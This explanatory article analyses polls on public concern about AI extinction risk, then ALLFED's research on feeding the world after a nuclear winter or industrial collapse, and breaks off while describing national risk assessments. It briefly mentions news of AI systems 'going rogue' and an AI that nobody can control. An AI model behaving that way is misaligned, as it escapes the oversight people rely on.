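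An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages about AI to find which would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

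This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that messages about extinction have no effect. All 18 might have an effect, or none might. Nobody had to sign a real petition, and three messages per theme is a small sample of the ways to discuss it. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes the approach that the results support, so they have an interest in the outcome, as the Observatory does in its own studies.

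These results are compatible with the Observatory's because they measure different things. An article can convince people that AI might kill everyone without making them do anything about it.

Barten does not appear to have answered Trippenbach and colleagues directly, but in December 2025 he argued that people who already connect AI with extinction often support strong measures such as a pause, so the task is to persuade more people of that connection. On its LinkedIn page, the group calls public awareness of existential risk "the only benchmark that matters". Barten also distinguished between rules aimed at extinction and rules aimed at problems such as job losses, and thought a majority for the first kind was still unlikely. A law of the second kind could protect every office worker's job and still leave a company free to build an AI that nobody can control.

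Campaigners can also cite *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) against the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. The finding does not rebut the complaint that such talk fails to get people to act.

The Existential Risk Observatory's own surveys show awareness rising from 7% of American respondents in 2022 to 34% in 2026. That rise is far too large for a few dozen articles to explain, and the group does not claim credit for it. Barten guesses that the latest increase came from faster AI progress and a summer of news about AI systems going rogue. If he is right, events persuaded people more than campaigners did, which is close to what Scholefield and colleagues expected when they wrote that people might respond only to concrete harm. They recommended requiring companies to report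 such harm.

Public opinion has since moved toward regulation, though much of the political action is about everyday concerns. A June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters found growing agreement between the parties on stricter rules, according to 600 WREC's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). Harici's *Bipartisan majority of US voters back strict government reviews for advanced AI* describes local anger over the electricity that data centers use. It also describes a bill by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders that would halt data center construction until Congress required government reviews of AI products, prevented mass job losses and limited increases in electricity prices. The halt could slow the development of dangerous AI, but of the three conditions, only the reviews might address loss of control, and only if the reviewers looked for it.

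## What do surveys show about public concern over catastrophic risks?

When a pollster raises the idea, most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Only about a third mention AI when asked an open-ended question about what might cause human extinction. The Global Challenges Foundation's surveys mostly used the first kind of question and the Existential Risk Observatory's the second, so their results give very different impressions of public opinion.

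### Two ways to ask

Surveys can use prompted questions, which ask people to judge a given danger or choose from a list, or open questions, where people write down whatever comes to mind.

In *British public perception of existential risks*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimated from the answers that 9% of the public would name AI. By comparison, about 17% picked AI when the polling company YouGov asked Britons a year earlier to pick up to three causes from a list.

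Climate change, by contrast, got a lower percentage on YouGov's list (38%) than on the open question (58%). Elsey and Moss think this is partly because nearly everyone in their survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average. AI's higher percentage on the list is more striking given that people were choosing fewer items.

There are two possible reasons why people might choose AI from a list of causes of extinction but not name it unprompted. They may not think of it until they see it on the list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list reassures them that it is a sensible answer.

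### The Global Challenges Foundation's polls

For its first poll, the Global Challenges Foundation (2014) surveyed more than 1,000 people online in each of nine countries about climate change, poverty and armed conflict. In the United States, 42% definitely considered climate change a severe threat to mankind, and another 36% thought it might be one.

For the *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017), the British polling company ComRes interviewed 8,101 adults aged 18 to 64 in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents said whether each of seven dangers, including AI, could be considered a global catastrophic risk, then ranked them by how urgently the world needed to respond.

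| Danger | Agreed it could be a global catastrophic risk | Ranked it in the top three for urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | 83% | 62% |
| Political violence escalating into war | 86% | 57% |
| Climate change | 84% | 56% |
| Other large-scale environmental damage | 86% | 40% |
| Natural epidemics and pandemics | 77% | 37% |
| Population growth | 80% | 32% |
| Artificial intelligence | 53% | 16% |

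AI came last on both questions, and 47% of respondents ranked it last of the seven dangers. If people had ranked the dangers at random, 43% would have put AI in their top three and 14% would have put it last.

The high rates of agreement in the first column are not very informative because the question was leading. It introduced the list as threats "that have been identified as global catastrophic risks" and then asked whether people agreed that they were. It also described such risks as events that could "affect" 10% of the world's population, which is a much lower bar than killing 10% and one that a bad flu season could meet. *Topline questionnaire*, from a 2018 American survey, also used a 10% threshold but called a global risk "an uncertain event or condition" and did not say that anyone had already put the items in that category.

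The wording about AI was even more leading because it mentioned "superhuman knowledge" and decisions that might threaten humanity. Even so, 42% disagreed that AI could be a global catastrophic risk. The ranking is better evidence than the agreement question because respondents can't rank every risk first, and it strongly suggests that people in 2017 did not consider AI a priority.

ComRes repeated the poll in 2018 with 10,030 adults, adding Russia and Sweden. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making*, political violence was the most common concern, at 88% of respondents, and more than 80% were concerned about weapons of mass destruction. The article gives no figure for AI.

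### Do seven in ten people want a new world body?

The most useful result for the foundation's work on global governance was public support for a new supranational organization "to make enforceable global decisions to address global risks". ComRes found that 71% of people wanted one in 2017 and about seven in ten did in 2018.

The 71% combines 31% who answered "yes, definitely" with 40% who answered "yes, maybe". The negative options were "no, probably not" and "no, definitely not". Because "maybe" appeared only in a yes option, the 71% probably includes some people who were undecided, although 8% chose "don't know".

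The introduction to the question also made the idea sound fairly safe. Respondents were told that a supranational organization places global interests above national ones, but also that it does not replace national governments, and the examples given were the European Union, NATO and the United Nations. NATO makes its decisions by consensus, so some people may have said yes to something much weaker than a body that could overrule their own government.

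Another question in the survey, on whether the current international system is capable of making the decisions that global risks require, can help show whether people were simply agreeing. People who think it is not capable have more reason to want a new organization, but 67% of them wanted one, compared with 79% of those who thought it was capable. In all, 42% of respondents both thought the current system was capable and wanted a new organization.

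Some of those people were probably agreeing to whatever the pollster proposed. They may also have liked international institutions in general. Support for a new body was 77% among people with confidence in the UN and 65% among people without it. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that much of the support did not come from dissatisfaction with the present system.

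An experiment by researchers in Oxford and Dublin gives a better idea of how much wording matters. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, they surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021 and gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of a world government. Support was 48% among people asked only about "the establishment of a world government", and 69% among those told that it would be democratic, deal with global issues and leave other matters to individual countries.

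A favorable description therefore raised support by about 20 percentage points. The two results are not directly comparable, because a world government is a bigger step than the organization ComRes described. In the United States, 45% supported a world government even when it was fully described, while 67% told ComRes that they wanted a supranational body. The 71% seems to mean that most people were open to the idea, and just under a third definitely wanted it.

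### What people name without a list

The Existential Risk Observatory tracks awareness over time by asking Americans for the three most probable causes of human extinction, as it does in its experiments. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they include AI in their answer. The share counted as aware has risen in every round, most recently from 24% to 34%.

Each round had about 300 participants, which is few enough for chance to matter. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people give some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To compare two rounds, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the square root. For the rise from 24% to 34%, assuming 300 people in each round:

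√(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.037

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or about 7 points here. The true rise was therefore probably somewhere between 3 and 17 points. The same calculation for the other rounds gives:

| Round | Named AI | Change since the previous round | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 0 to +10 |
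| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | −2 to +8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | +3 to +15 |
| Summer 2026 | 34% | +10 points | +3 to +17 |

The change from 12% to 15% could easily be chance, and the change before it is only just larger than chance might produce. But the rise over the whole period is 27 points, with an interval of about 21 to 33, so sampling error can't explain it.

It is less certain that awareness has started to rise faster. The increase from 15% to 24% took 20 months, and the next 10 points took less than a year. At the earlier pace, the share would have risen by about 4 points in nine months, which is just inside the interval for the latest change.

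### Who answers, and who counts the answers

These calculations assume a random sample of Americans, but the Observatory recruits through Prolific, whose participants skew liberal. A constant bias would distort the level of concern more than the trend, but the effect of a liberal sample has probably grown. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

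Suppose the country is half liberal and half conservative, ignoring moderates, but a survey panel is 70% liberal. On YouGov's figures, concern would have risen by 9 points in the country and 13 points in the panel. Pollsters can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Elsey and Moss also used Prolific, but they weighted their results by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. Otto Barten describes no such adjustment in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

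Researchers also have to decide how to classify each answer. The Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Elsey and Moss counted robots as AI and put general references to technology in a separate category. They used an AI model to sort the answers, then checked its work by hand. Any reasonable rule works for measuring a trend if it stays the same from year to year, but the choice of rule can affect the share of answers counted as AI.

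Results for Britain suggest that these details matter a good deal. *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives the Observatory's figures for awareness as 15% in the United States and 19% in Britain. Elsey and Moss asked much the same question there in the summer of 2024 and found 9%. If the Observatory surveyed 300 people in Britain too, the gap is far too large to be sampling error. The most likely causes are differences in weighting, coding or the people who took part.

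"Aware" is also a slightly misleading label. Someone who has read three books about AI risk but thinks nuclear war, pandemics and climate change are more likely to cause extinction would count as unaware. And because respondents can list only three risks, mentions of AI can rise when another danger drops out of the news. Elsey and Moss suspected a similar effect among supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, who tended to be the most likely to mention AI. Those voters were much less likely to mention climate change, which left room for a less obvious answer.

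Barten calls the method rough, noting that some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. He doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful by itself. He puts more trust in the upward trend, which seems right.

### Are people becoming more worried about AI in general?

Other pollsters have found widespread concern about AI, but not always a steady rise. The Elders, a group of former presidents and other senior figures, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. According to The Elders' *Existential threats*, 76% considered climate change a significant threat, 71% pandemics and 60% AI. AI again ranked lower, but the gap between AI and pandemics was 11 points, compared with 24 in the 2017 ComRes poll. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so this is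 only a rough sign that concern about AI was catching up.

Many of the 60% who saw a "significant threat" may have been thinking of job losses or cyberattacks rather than extinction. In the same survey, 81% were worried about automation taking jobs and 80% about cyberattacks that use AI. Of all respondents, 29% said they knew little or nothing about the risks of AI.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five recent US surveys on AI. The percentages varied with the wording of the questions, but in every survey more people were negative than positive. In a Pew Research Center survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Without that middle option, the negative and positive shares would probably both have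 been larger.

Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked the same question every year since 2021, shows the "more concerned" group growing from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and then staying between 50% and 52%. Over roughly the same three years of little change, the Observatory's figure nearly tripled, from 12% to 34%. That rise seems to reflect people who were already uneasy about AI beginning to connect it with extinction, rather than a general turn against AI, although a different panel and a much smaller sample could also account for some of the difference.

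### Why 73% are concerned but only 34% mention AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is about twice the share who named AI in the Observatory's latest round, but the two results don't conflict.

The main reason is that people can be concerned about any number of things, but the Observatory lets them name only three. Suppose someone thinks the chance of extinction this century is 5% from nuclear war, 4% from a pandemic, 3% from climate change and 2% from AI. They could honestly tell Quinnipiac that they were somewhat concerned about AI, but would still leave it off a list of three.

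Memory also affects the results, because Quinnipiac's respondents only had to react to an idea the pollster presented, while the Observatory's had to think of it themselves. The effects that Elsey and Moss described, which make unfamiliar answers seem plausible and embarrassing ones seem acceptable, would also raise the prompted figure. Some people may agree that they are concerned because the question implies there is something to be concerned about.

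"Somewhat concerned" is also an easy standard to meet, and fewer people agree with stronger claims. About two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But in a poll of 3,008 people in May and June, only 27% of registered voters considered extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). At about the same time, YouGov (2026) asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed.

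All of these questions were prompted, yet their results range from 22% to 73%, so the exact claim respondents are asked about matters at least as much as whether the pollster supplies a list. The Observatory's 34% can be higher than the 27% who thought extinction likely because a person can name AI as one of the three most probable causes while thinking that none of them will happen.

Neither kind of question measures how much people care about these risks compared with their other concerns. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction left it out of their top two. A politician who saw only the 73% figure would expect far more pressure from voters than these answers suggest.

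## How does ALLFED propose to feed people after a global catastrophe?

ALLFED proposes to stretch existing food supplies while quickly scaling up new foods that need little or no sunlight. People would ration their stocks and stop using crops for animal feed or fuel. In ALLFED's main model, this could feed everyone even after the worst nuclear winter that researchers consider plausible, but only if countries keep trading food.

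### From mushrooms to natural gas

When ALLFED started in 2017, no other organization was working on food for disasters of that size, by its own account. The mushrooms that first gave Denkenberger the idea now play only a small part in its plans. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, a review meant to update Denkenberger and Pearce's book, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025) calculate that the world's 2021 mushroom harvest contained only about 0.2% of the calories humanity needs. Mushrooms are mostly water and take more money and energy per calorie to grow than many other foods, though they could supply vitamin D. ALLFED (2024) also reported that foraging for earthworms would cost too much and yield too little. ALLFED's own researchers wrote much of the literature on these foods, so it is reassuring that it publishes such results.

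According to García Martínez and colleagues, a resilient food must be able to feed a significant part of the world, stay in production during the catastrophe, and reach large volumes before stored food runs out. The last requirement is hard to meet because the world stores only about six months' worth of food.

### Two ways to lose a harvest

An abrupt sunlight reduction scenario begins when a nuclear war, an enormous eruption or an asteroid impact sends soot or sulfur into the stratosphere. Rain forms below the stratosphere and so can't wash the particles out, which means they can block sunlight for years. The world becomes colder and drier, and in many places the growing season becomes too short for crops.

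Most of ALLFED's work on this scenario uses a severe case, 150 Tg (150 million tonnes) of soot. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, describes a war between Russia and the United States that could produce this much soot, with 4,400 nuclear explosions over cities. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands would be 16°C colder on average, with 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain.

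Crop models estimate that roughly 80 to 90% of calories would be lost in the worst year. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, estimated a loss of 85% for six major crops. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, which used a different crop model, estimated 80% for maize.

A smaller war would do less damage. ALLFED's median estimate for a war between NATO and Russia is about 30 Tg. Blouin and colleagues found losses of 23% at 16 Tg and 53% at 47 Tg, and linear interpolation gives about 37% at 30 Tg.

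Global catastrophic infrastructure loss is the loss of electricity and industry without a change in the weather. The cause could be a cyberattack, a solar storm, a very deadly pandemic, or the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Farmers would lose fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation pumps and machinery. García Martínez and colleagues cite estimates that yields would fall by 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soybeans and 48% for corn.

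A nuclear war could cause both problems at once. ALLFED reports that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industrial infrastructure and, by breaking supply chains, reduce global industrial output by 25%. Suppose that the change in climate costs farmers 35% of their yields and the shortage of fertilizer and other inputs costs them 20%. The 20% comes off what the cold has left, so the two losses multiply:

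0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

Farmers would harvest 52% of normal yields. This figure comes from multiplying the effects of two problems, which assumes that neither changes the size of the other. That assumption may be slightly wrong. For example, a crop stunted by cold may lose less from a lack of fertilizer.

The world grows far more food than people need, so losing almost half the harvest would not necessarily cause famine. Rivers and colleagues calculate that, after normal waste, the supply of food people could eat equals 191% of humanity's minimum needs, though much of it goes to animals and biofuels. If the supply fell to 52% of its current level, it would still cover about 99% of those needs, provided people ate all of it and shared it evenly. In the 150 Tg case, the remaining 15% would cover only about 29%, not counting food in storage. Sharing food and diverting crops to people might therefore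 be almost enough after ALLFED's median war, but a severe nuclear winter would also require a great deal of new food.

### Stretching the food that exists

Countries normally keep some food in reserve in case the next harvest is poor. Rivers and colleagues propose using up this reserve too, but saving much of the stored food for the coldest years. People would also slaughter many of their animals and dry, salt or can the meat.

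ALLFED assumes that food prices would triple and that this would cut waste from 24–29% of production to 6–10%. That seems plausible, but prices that high would also leave many poor people unable to buy enough food.

Diverting crops from animals to people would provide more food. Animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%. Chickens, which are relatively efficient, eat about 8 calories for each calorie they provide, and cattle eat more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that people would have about 70% more calories if they ate all the crops themselves, enough for up to 4 billion more people. The corn that Americans turned into ethanol in 2022 could have fed about 600 million people.

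Feeding people the crops now used for biofuel and animal feed is the most convincing of ALLFED's proposals because it needs no new technology, and high grain prices would encourage farmers and fuel companies to make the switch. Prices might work slowly, though. Rivers and colleagues assume it would take six months to divert biofuel crops and a year to divert animal feed, and think a faster switch might require legislation. Many governments now require a fixed volume of biofuel however bad the harvest is. García Martínez and colleagues suggest letting that requirement lapse when food becomes very expensive.

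People would also get less vitamin B12, iron, calcium and other nutrients that now come from meat, eggs and milk. They would need other sources of these nutrients, perhaps including milk from cows that eat only grass and straw.

### Moving crops toward the equator

In a severe nuclear winter, parts of the tropics would have weather more like the weather in today's cooler farming regions, so farmers there could switch to crops such as potatoes, wheat and canola. *A Transfer of Agricultural Practices from North to Equatorial Regions* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2025) suggests that they could also use simple northern methods of protecting plants from frost.

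Blouin and colleagues simulated six crops at 16, 47 and 150 Tg of soot. *Software and Data for Nuclear Winter Simulations* (2025) lists the crops as maize, wheat, soybeans, rice, potatoes and canola. In the simulations, the best response to mild cooling was to plant more high-calorie warm-season crops, such as rice and maize, while severe cooling called for much more canola and other cold-tolerant crops. Farmers who misjudged the severity could therefore plant the wrong crops.

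At 150 Tg, the cold would cut food production to 15% of normal in the worst years, and relocation could double that to 30%. By the ratio from Rivers and colleagues, 30% would meet about 57% of humanity's minimum needs if none of the food went to animals. The extra food alone would be enough for more than 2 billion people, but famine would still be widespread.

The new crops would also take time to arrive. Rivers and colleagues assume that relocation would take ten months to improve harvests, and would then increase them by about half rather than double them. The countries with the right seeds would mostly be in the north and those with usable land in the tropics, so they would have to cooperate. Many farmers would be growing crops they had never grown before.

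Until recently, nobody had tested whether staple crops would grow in a nuclear winter. In *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026) grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. At tropical settings of 18 to 20°C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the global average. Canola and potatoes seemed to do about as well as normal.

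At temperate settings, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers still recovered the equivalent of 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would get much less from a flattened field. Wheat in a brighter chamber stayed upright, so the dim light probably caused the collapse. Existing crop models don't include this kind of failure and may overestimate cereal yields outside the tropics. The experiment used only six pots of wheat in the tropical chamber and single pots of canola and potatoes, but its result for the tropics supports the basic idea of relocation.

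### Seaweed

Seaweed could grow well in a nuclear winter. As the surface of the sea cools, it mixes more with deeper water, which brings up nutrients. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War*, Jehn, Dingal and colleagues (2024) found that the more severe the war, the faster seaweed would grow in tropical oceans. They calculated that seaweed farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand within about 9 to 14 months.

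People could not eat that much seaweed, because it contains a lot of fiber and iodine. Rivers and colleagues limit it to 10% of a person's calories. Some of the rest could feed animals, and some could become biofuel.

In *Seaweed cultivation*, Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025) estimated what seaweed farming would cost. They divided coastal waters into small cells and kept those within 46 kilometers of a port and no more than 100 meters deep. For each cell, they combined the simulated growth of one species, *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, with local wages and energy prices, and chose the cheapest methods of farming and drying.

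In their model, farmers start with 12 tonnes of wet seaweed per hectare and harvest when it reaches 36. Growth slows as the plants begin to shade each other. Where seaweed grows by about 5% a day, a crop takes 96 days and a hectare yields 10 dry tonnes a year. At 15% a day, a crop takes 29 days and a hectare yields 33 dry tonnes a year.

Hinge and colleagues also assumed that construction would cost 47% more than usual because crews would work around the clock, and that investors would have only six years of sales to earn a 10% annual return. Even so, they found that the world could produce about 250 million dry tonnes a year for $500 a tonne or less, and 750 million for $1,000 or less. Supplying 10% of humanity's calories would cost up to $524 a tonne. At that price, a day's worth of calories would cost about $0.63, before transport and retail.

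Drying accounts for about half the cost of the seaweed, which is 89% water. In most of the best growing areas, the air would be too humid to dry it without fuel. Drying enough seaweed to supply 10% of the world's calories would take about 350 million tonnes of coal a year, around 4% of global production.

The farms would also have to expand from about 160,000 hectares in 2015 to more than 15 million. On the cheapest farms, people work by hand from small boats, and each hectare takes 2,477 hours of labor a year. At that rate, 15 million hectares would need about 16 million people working 44 hours a week, not counting those who dry the crop.

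Rope is another bottleneck. Rivers and colleagues estimate that building 2,100 square kilometers of farms a day would take 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope daily, about 300 times what the industry produced in 2016. At that pace, 15 million hectares would be ready in about ten weeks. Spreading the work over a year would still require roughly 60 times the 2016 output. The world makes enough plastic for the rope but lacks the machines to twist it. ALLFED (2023) asked donors to fund work on this problem, and researchers have since found that strips of denim may be strong enough to use instead.

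### Greenhouses and factories

Simple greenhouses made of wood and plastic sheeting could warm crops in places that had become too cold. García Martínez and colleagues cite an estimate that these greenhouses could meet about 30% of the world's food needs after the first year. Rivers and colleagues assume that construction would start after two months and eventually cover 190 million hectares, almost 150 times the area of greenhouses in 2019.

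The supply of plastic sheeting might limit how fast people could build greenhouses. The sheeting also blocks some light, and plants would already have little of it in a nuclear winter. Because greenhouse food is relatively expensive, people might buy cheaper food first, leaving builders little reason to keep building.

Factories could make other foods that hardly depend on the weather. Wood and straw consist largely of cellulose, a chain of sugar molecules that factories can break apart. Paper mills already have much of the necessary equipment. Rivers and colleagues assume that two thirds of the world's paper mills would switch to making sugar and that the conversions would start after two months. Sugar could fill an early gap in calories, but people can't live on it alone.

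Protein could come from bacteria that feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Companies already make it this way, mostly for animal feed. Building new factories would take longer than converting paper mills, and *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* gives a delay of about a year before the protein would be available. Chemists can also turn paraffin from oil into edible fat, though Rivers and colleagues did not include fat in their model.

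| Food | Raw material | Most it could supply | Cost of a day's calories for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar | Wood and crop residues | All the world's calories | $0.43–0.91 |
| Microbial protein | Natural gas | Nearly three times the world's calories | $1.65–2.81 |
| Synthetic fat | Paraffin from oil | 8–17% of the world's calories | $0.74–2.71 |

These estimates come from García Martínez and colleagues. The quantities for sugar and protein are theoretical limits, because producing them would take all the wood that people now cut and all the natural gas they now produce. People wouldn't want to live entirely on bacteria, and using bacterial protein only to meet a person's protein needs would be much more affordable, at $0.15 to $0.25 a day.

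*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers an even harsher case, in which the United States loses all its agriculture without warning when its food stocks are lowest. It concludes that the country could probably still build enough methane protein factories before the food ran out. People would also need other foods or supplements, which would be possible but difficult to produce in time. The conclusion applies to a rich country with plenty of natural gas and a large construction industry, so it is little guide to what Chad or Nepal could do.

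### Adding up the calories

Rivers and colleagues combined these measures in a month-by-month, ten-year model of the 150 Tg winter. The model allocates the available food to give people as much as possible in the worst month. It does this for each country separately if food trade has stopped, or for the whole world if trade continues.

The results show what percentage of people could receive 2,100 calories a day if everyone else received nothing:

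| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; some feed and biofuel crops diverted | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food | 37% | – |
| People's needs met before those of animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Relocated crops, seaweed, greenhouses, sugar and microbial protein | 68% | 109% |

Without trade, each new food adds only 2 to 6 percentage points when Rivers and colleagues introduce it by itself, so the plan doesn't depend on any one of them, and the others would still help if greenhouses failed.

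Trade matters more than any single food. It raises the result by 41 points once the new foods are available, compared with 18 points before. Tropical coasts could grow more seaweed than local people could eat, but without trade the surplus would not reach people in colder countries.

Nigeria has a late growing season and little stored food, so without trade many people there would starve in the first six months, before most of the new foods arrived.

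Even the most favorable result, 109%, leaves little room for error. Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case, and it also assumes that someone has already spent $30 million to $300 million on research, pilot plants and planning. ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 and could not pay for that itself.

### Farming without electricity

If industry collapsed, most of the factory foods would be impossible to make. ALLFED's research on this scenario mostly covers how to keep farms, vehicles and homes going with wood, animals and human muscle.

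When wood gets very hot without enough air to burn completely, it gives off a flammable gas that can power an engine. ALLFED's researchers have studied using this gas in tectors and delivery trucks, and in modified cars that would generate electricity for critical services. They also built a bicycle-powered wood chipper. In another project, they converted an electric oven into a wood stove that, according to ALLFED, gave 5.4 kilowatts of useful heat at 68% efficiency. These prototypes show that the devices can work, but supplying a country would mean converting a huge number of engines without functioning industry.

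Farmers could plow with animals if industry collapsed. *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues, 2025) models this in the worst combination, a 150 Tg winter with no industry and no fertilizer, and assigns each country's working animals to growing winter wheat. In the model, the animals could cultivate more than 700 million hectares of existing cropland and 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. Farmers would produce 8.3 billion tons of wheat over seven years and feed a quarter of it to the animals.

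The harvest would eventually contain 80% of the calories humanity needs, but would meet only 30% of those needs after some of it was fed to animals and without trade to move the surplus. According to a summary on ALLFED's website, the method could feed more than half of the world's population by the fourth year, but that seems to describe how much food farmers could produce rather than how much would reach people. The growth chamber experiment also raises doubts about growing wheat outside the tropics, although flattened wheat would be less of a problem for people who already have to harvest by hand.

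In a pandemic, power stations and farm machinery would still work, but the people who run them might be sick or afraid to come in. ALLFED has drafted a plan under which vital workers would get protective equipment first and, if necessary, live apart from everyone else. Its researchers used simulations to compare the supply of this equipment with the amount that workers in food, water and other essential services would need.

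For emergency air filtration, ALLFED considered reusing existing filters, such as the large ones that coal power plants use to catch dust. Some countries could have enough within a year, but that would be too slow for a fast-spreading pandemic. ALLFED suggests adding ultraviolet light or glycol vapors, which can both inactivate germs in the air.

The likelihood of a worldwide collapse is very uncertain. ALLFED estimated that a severe solar storm, one of the suggested causes, could leave up to 1% of people in Europe and North America without power, and concluded that a global catastrophe from such a storm was very unlikely.

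### Would there be a nuclear winter?

The amount of soot is the most disputed part of the science. It depends on how many weapons the countries use, what they aim at, how well modern cities burn, and how much smoke rises into the stratosphere. Published views range from nuclear winter being impossible to almost certain. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expect much milder effects than the scientists whose climate simulations ALLFED uses, but outsiders can't easily check their work because the data and code are hard to get.

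ALLFED's models don't settle this question, because Rivers and Hinge and their colleagues assume 150 Tg of soot and study how people could respond. The agreement between crop models is also less reassuring than it looks, since a second crop model can't correct a mistake in the climate simulation it starts from.

Rivers and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1% a year for the chance of nuclear war, but most such wars would presumably involve far fewer than 4,400 explosions over cities. If the skeptics are right about soot, the main remaining causes of lost sunlight are volcanoes and asteroids. Rivers and colleagues put the chance of a supervolcano eruption at about 0.01% a year, or 1% a century, and the chance of a large asteroid or comet impact at a hundredth of that. Preparing might still be worthwhile then, but the case would be much weaker.

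### Would people be able to carry out the plan?

Nobody has tried to increase production of any of these foods at close to the necessary speed. Rivers and colleagues include short delays in their model, such as one month before people start building seaweed farms, but a government might take that long to decide who is in charge. García Martínez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend practical trials, such as building a protein plant around the clock or asking farmers to switch suddenly to an unfamiliar crop.

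Another weakness of the industrial foods is that they would help most in countries too cold to grow much, including the United States and Russia, which are also the countries under attack in the war that Rivers and colleagues describe. But the model leaves out destroyed factories and power grids, shortages of fertilizer or seeds, and frozen pipes, which another ALLFED study found could cut off water to more than two billion city dwellers.

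The assumption that trade would continue is probably the most doubtful. Governments restricted food exports during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which were all much smaller crises than a nuclear winter. Rivers and colleagues think most food trade would probably stop unless countries had agreed beforehand to continue it. They hope governments would be more willing to export food if they knew their countries could produce more. That makes sense for countries with long tropical coasts, but less so for those already short of food.

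Rivers and colleagues assume that food still moves freely within each country, even in their results without trade. They leave out riots, hoarding, mass migration and further fighting, and say that their percentages are therefore upper limits on how many people would survive. The Second World War gives some hope, because British farmers quickly switched to staple crops and rationing improved the diets of the poorest people. But Britain still had a working government and could import food from countries the war had barely touched.

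García Martínez and colleagues ask whether some shocks would be so large that society would break down however well it had prepared, but they don't know the answer. In response, ALLFED encourages governments to make national plans in advance, so that officials would at least know what to do in the first weeks, while there was still food in storage.

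## How do small groups get catastrophic risk into national plans?

A small group that wants a government to prepare for a rare disaster usually tries to get that disaster into the national disaster plan, because ministries mostly prepare for what is in the plan. In Argentina, a new nonprofit wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for a government commission in 2023. The plan the government approved in April 2026 does not cover the subject.

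### How a national risk assessment works

Officials usually start with a list of things that could go wrong. For each, they write a bad but plausible scenario, such as a flood that reaches the center of the capital. They estimate how likely it is within a fixed period, often a few years, and how much harm it would do in deaths, money and disruption. They then plot the scenarios on a chart of likelihood against impact and make a ministry responsible for each. Britain's National Risk Register is a well-known example.

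The scoring can hide very large disasters. Suppose a country scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A chance below 0.2% in five years scores 1, and a chance of 5 to 25% scores 4. About a hundred deaths score 3, and more than 1,000 score 5. The table compares a flood with a supervolcano eruption that has a 0.01% chance each year and would starve a million of the country's people.

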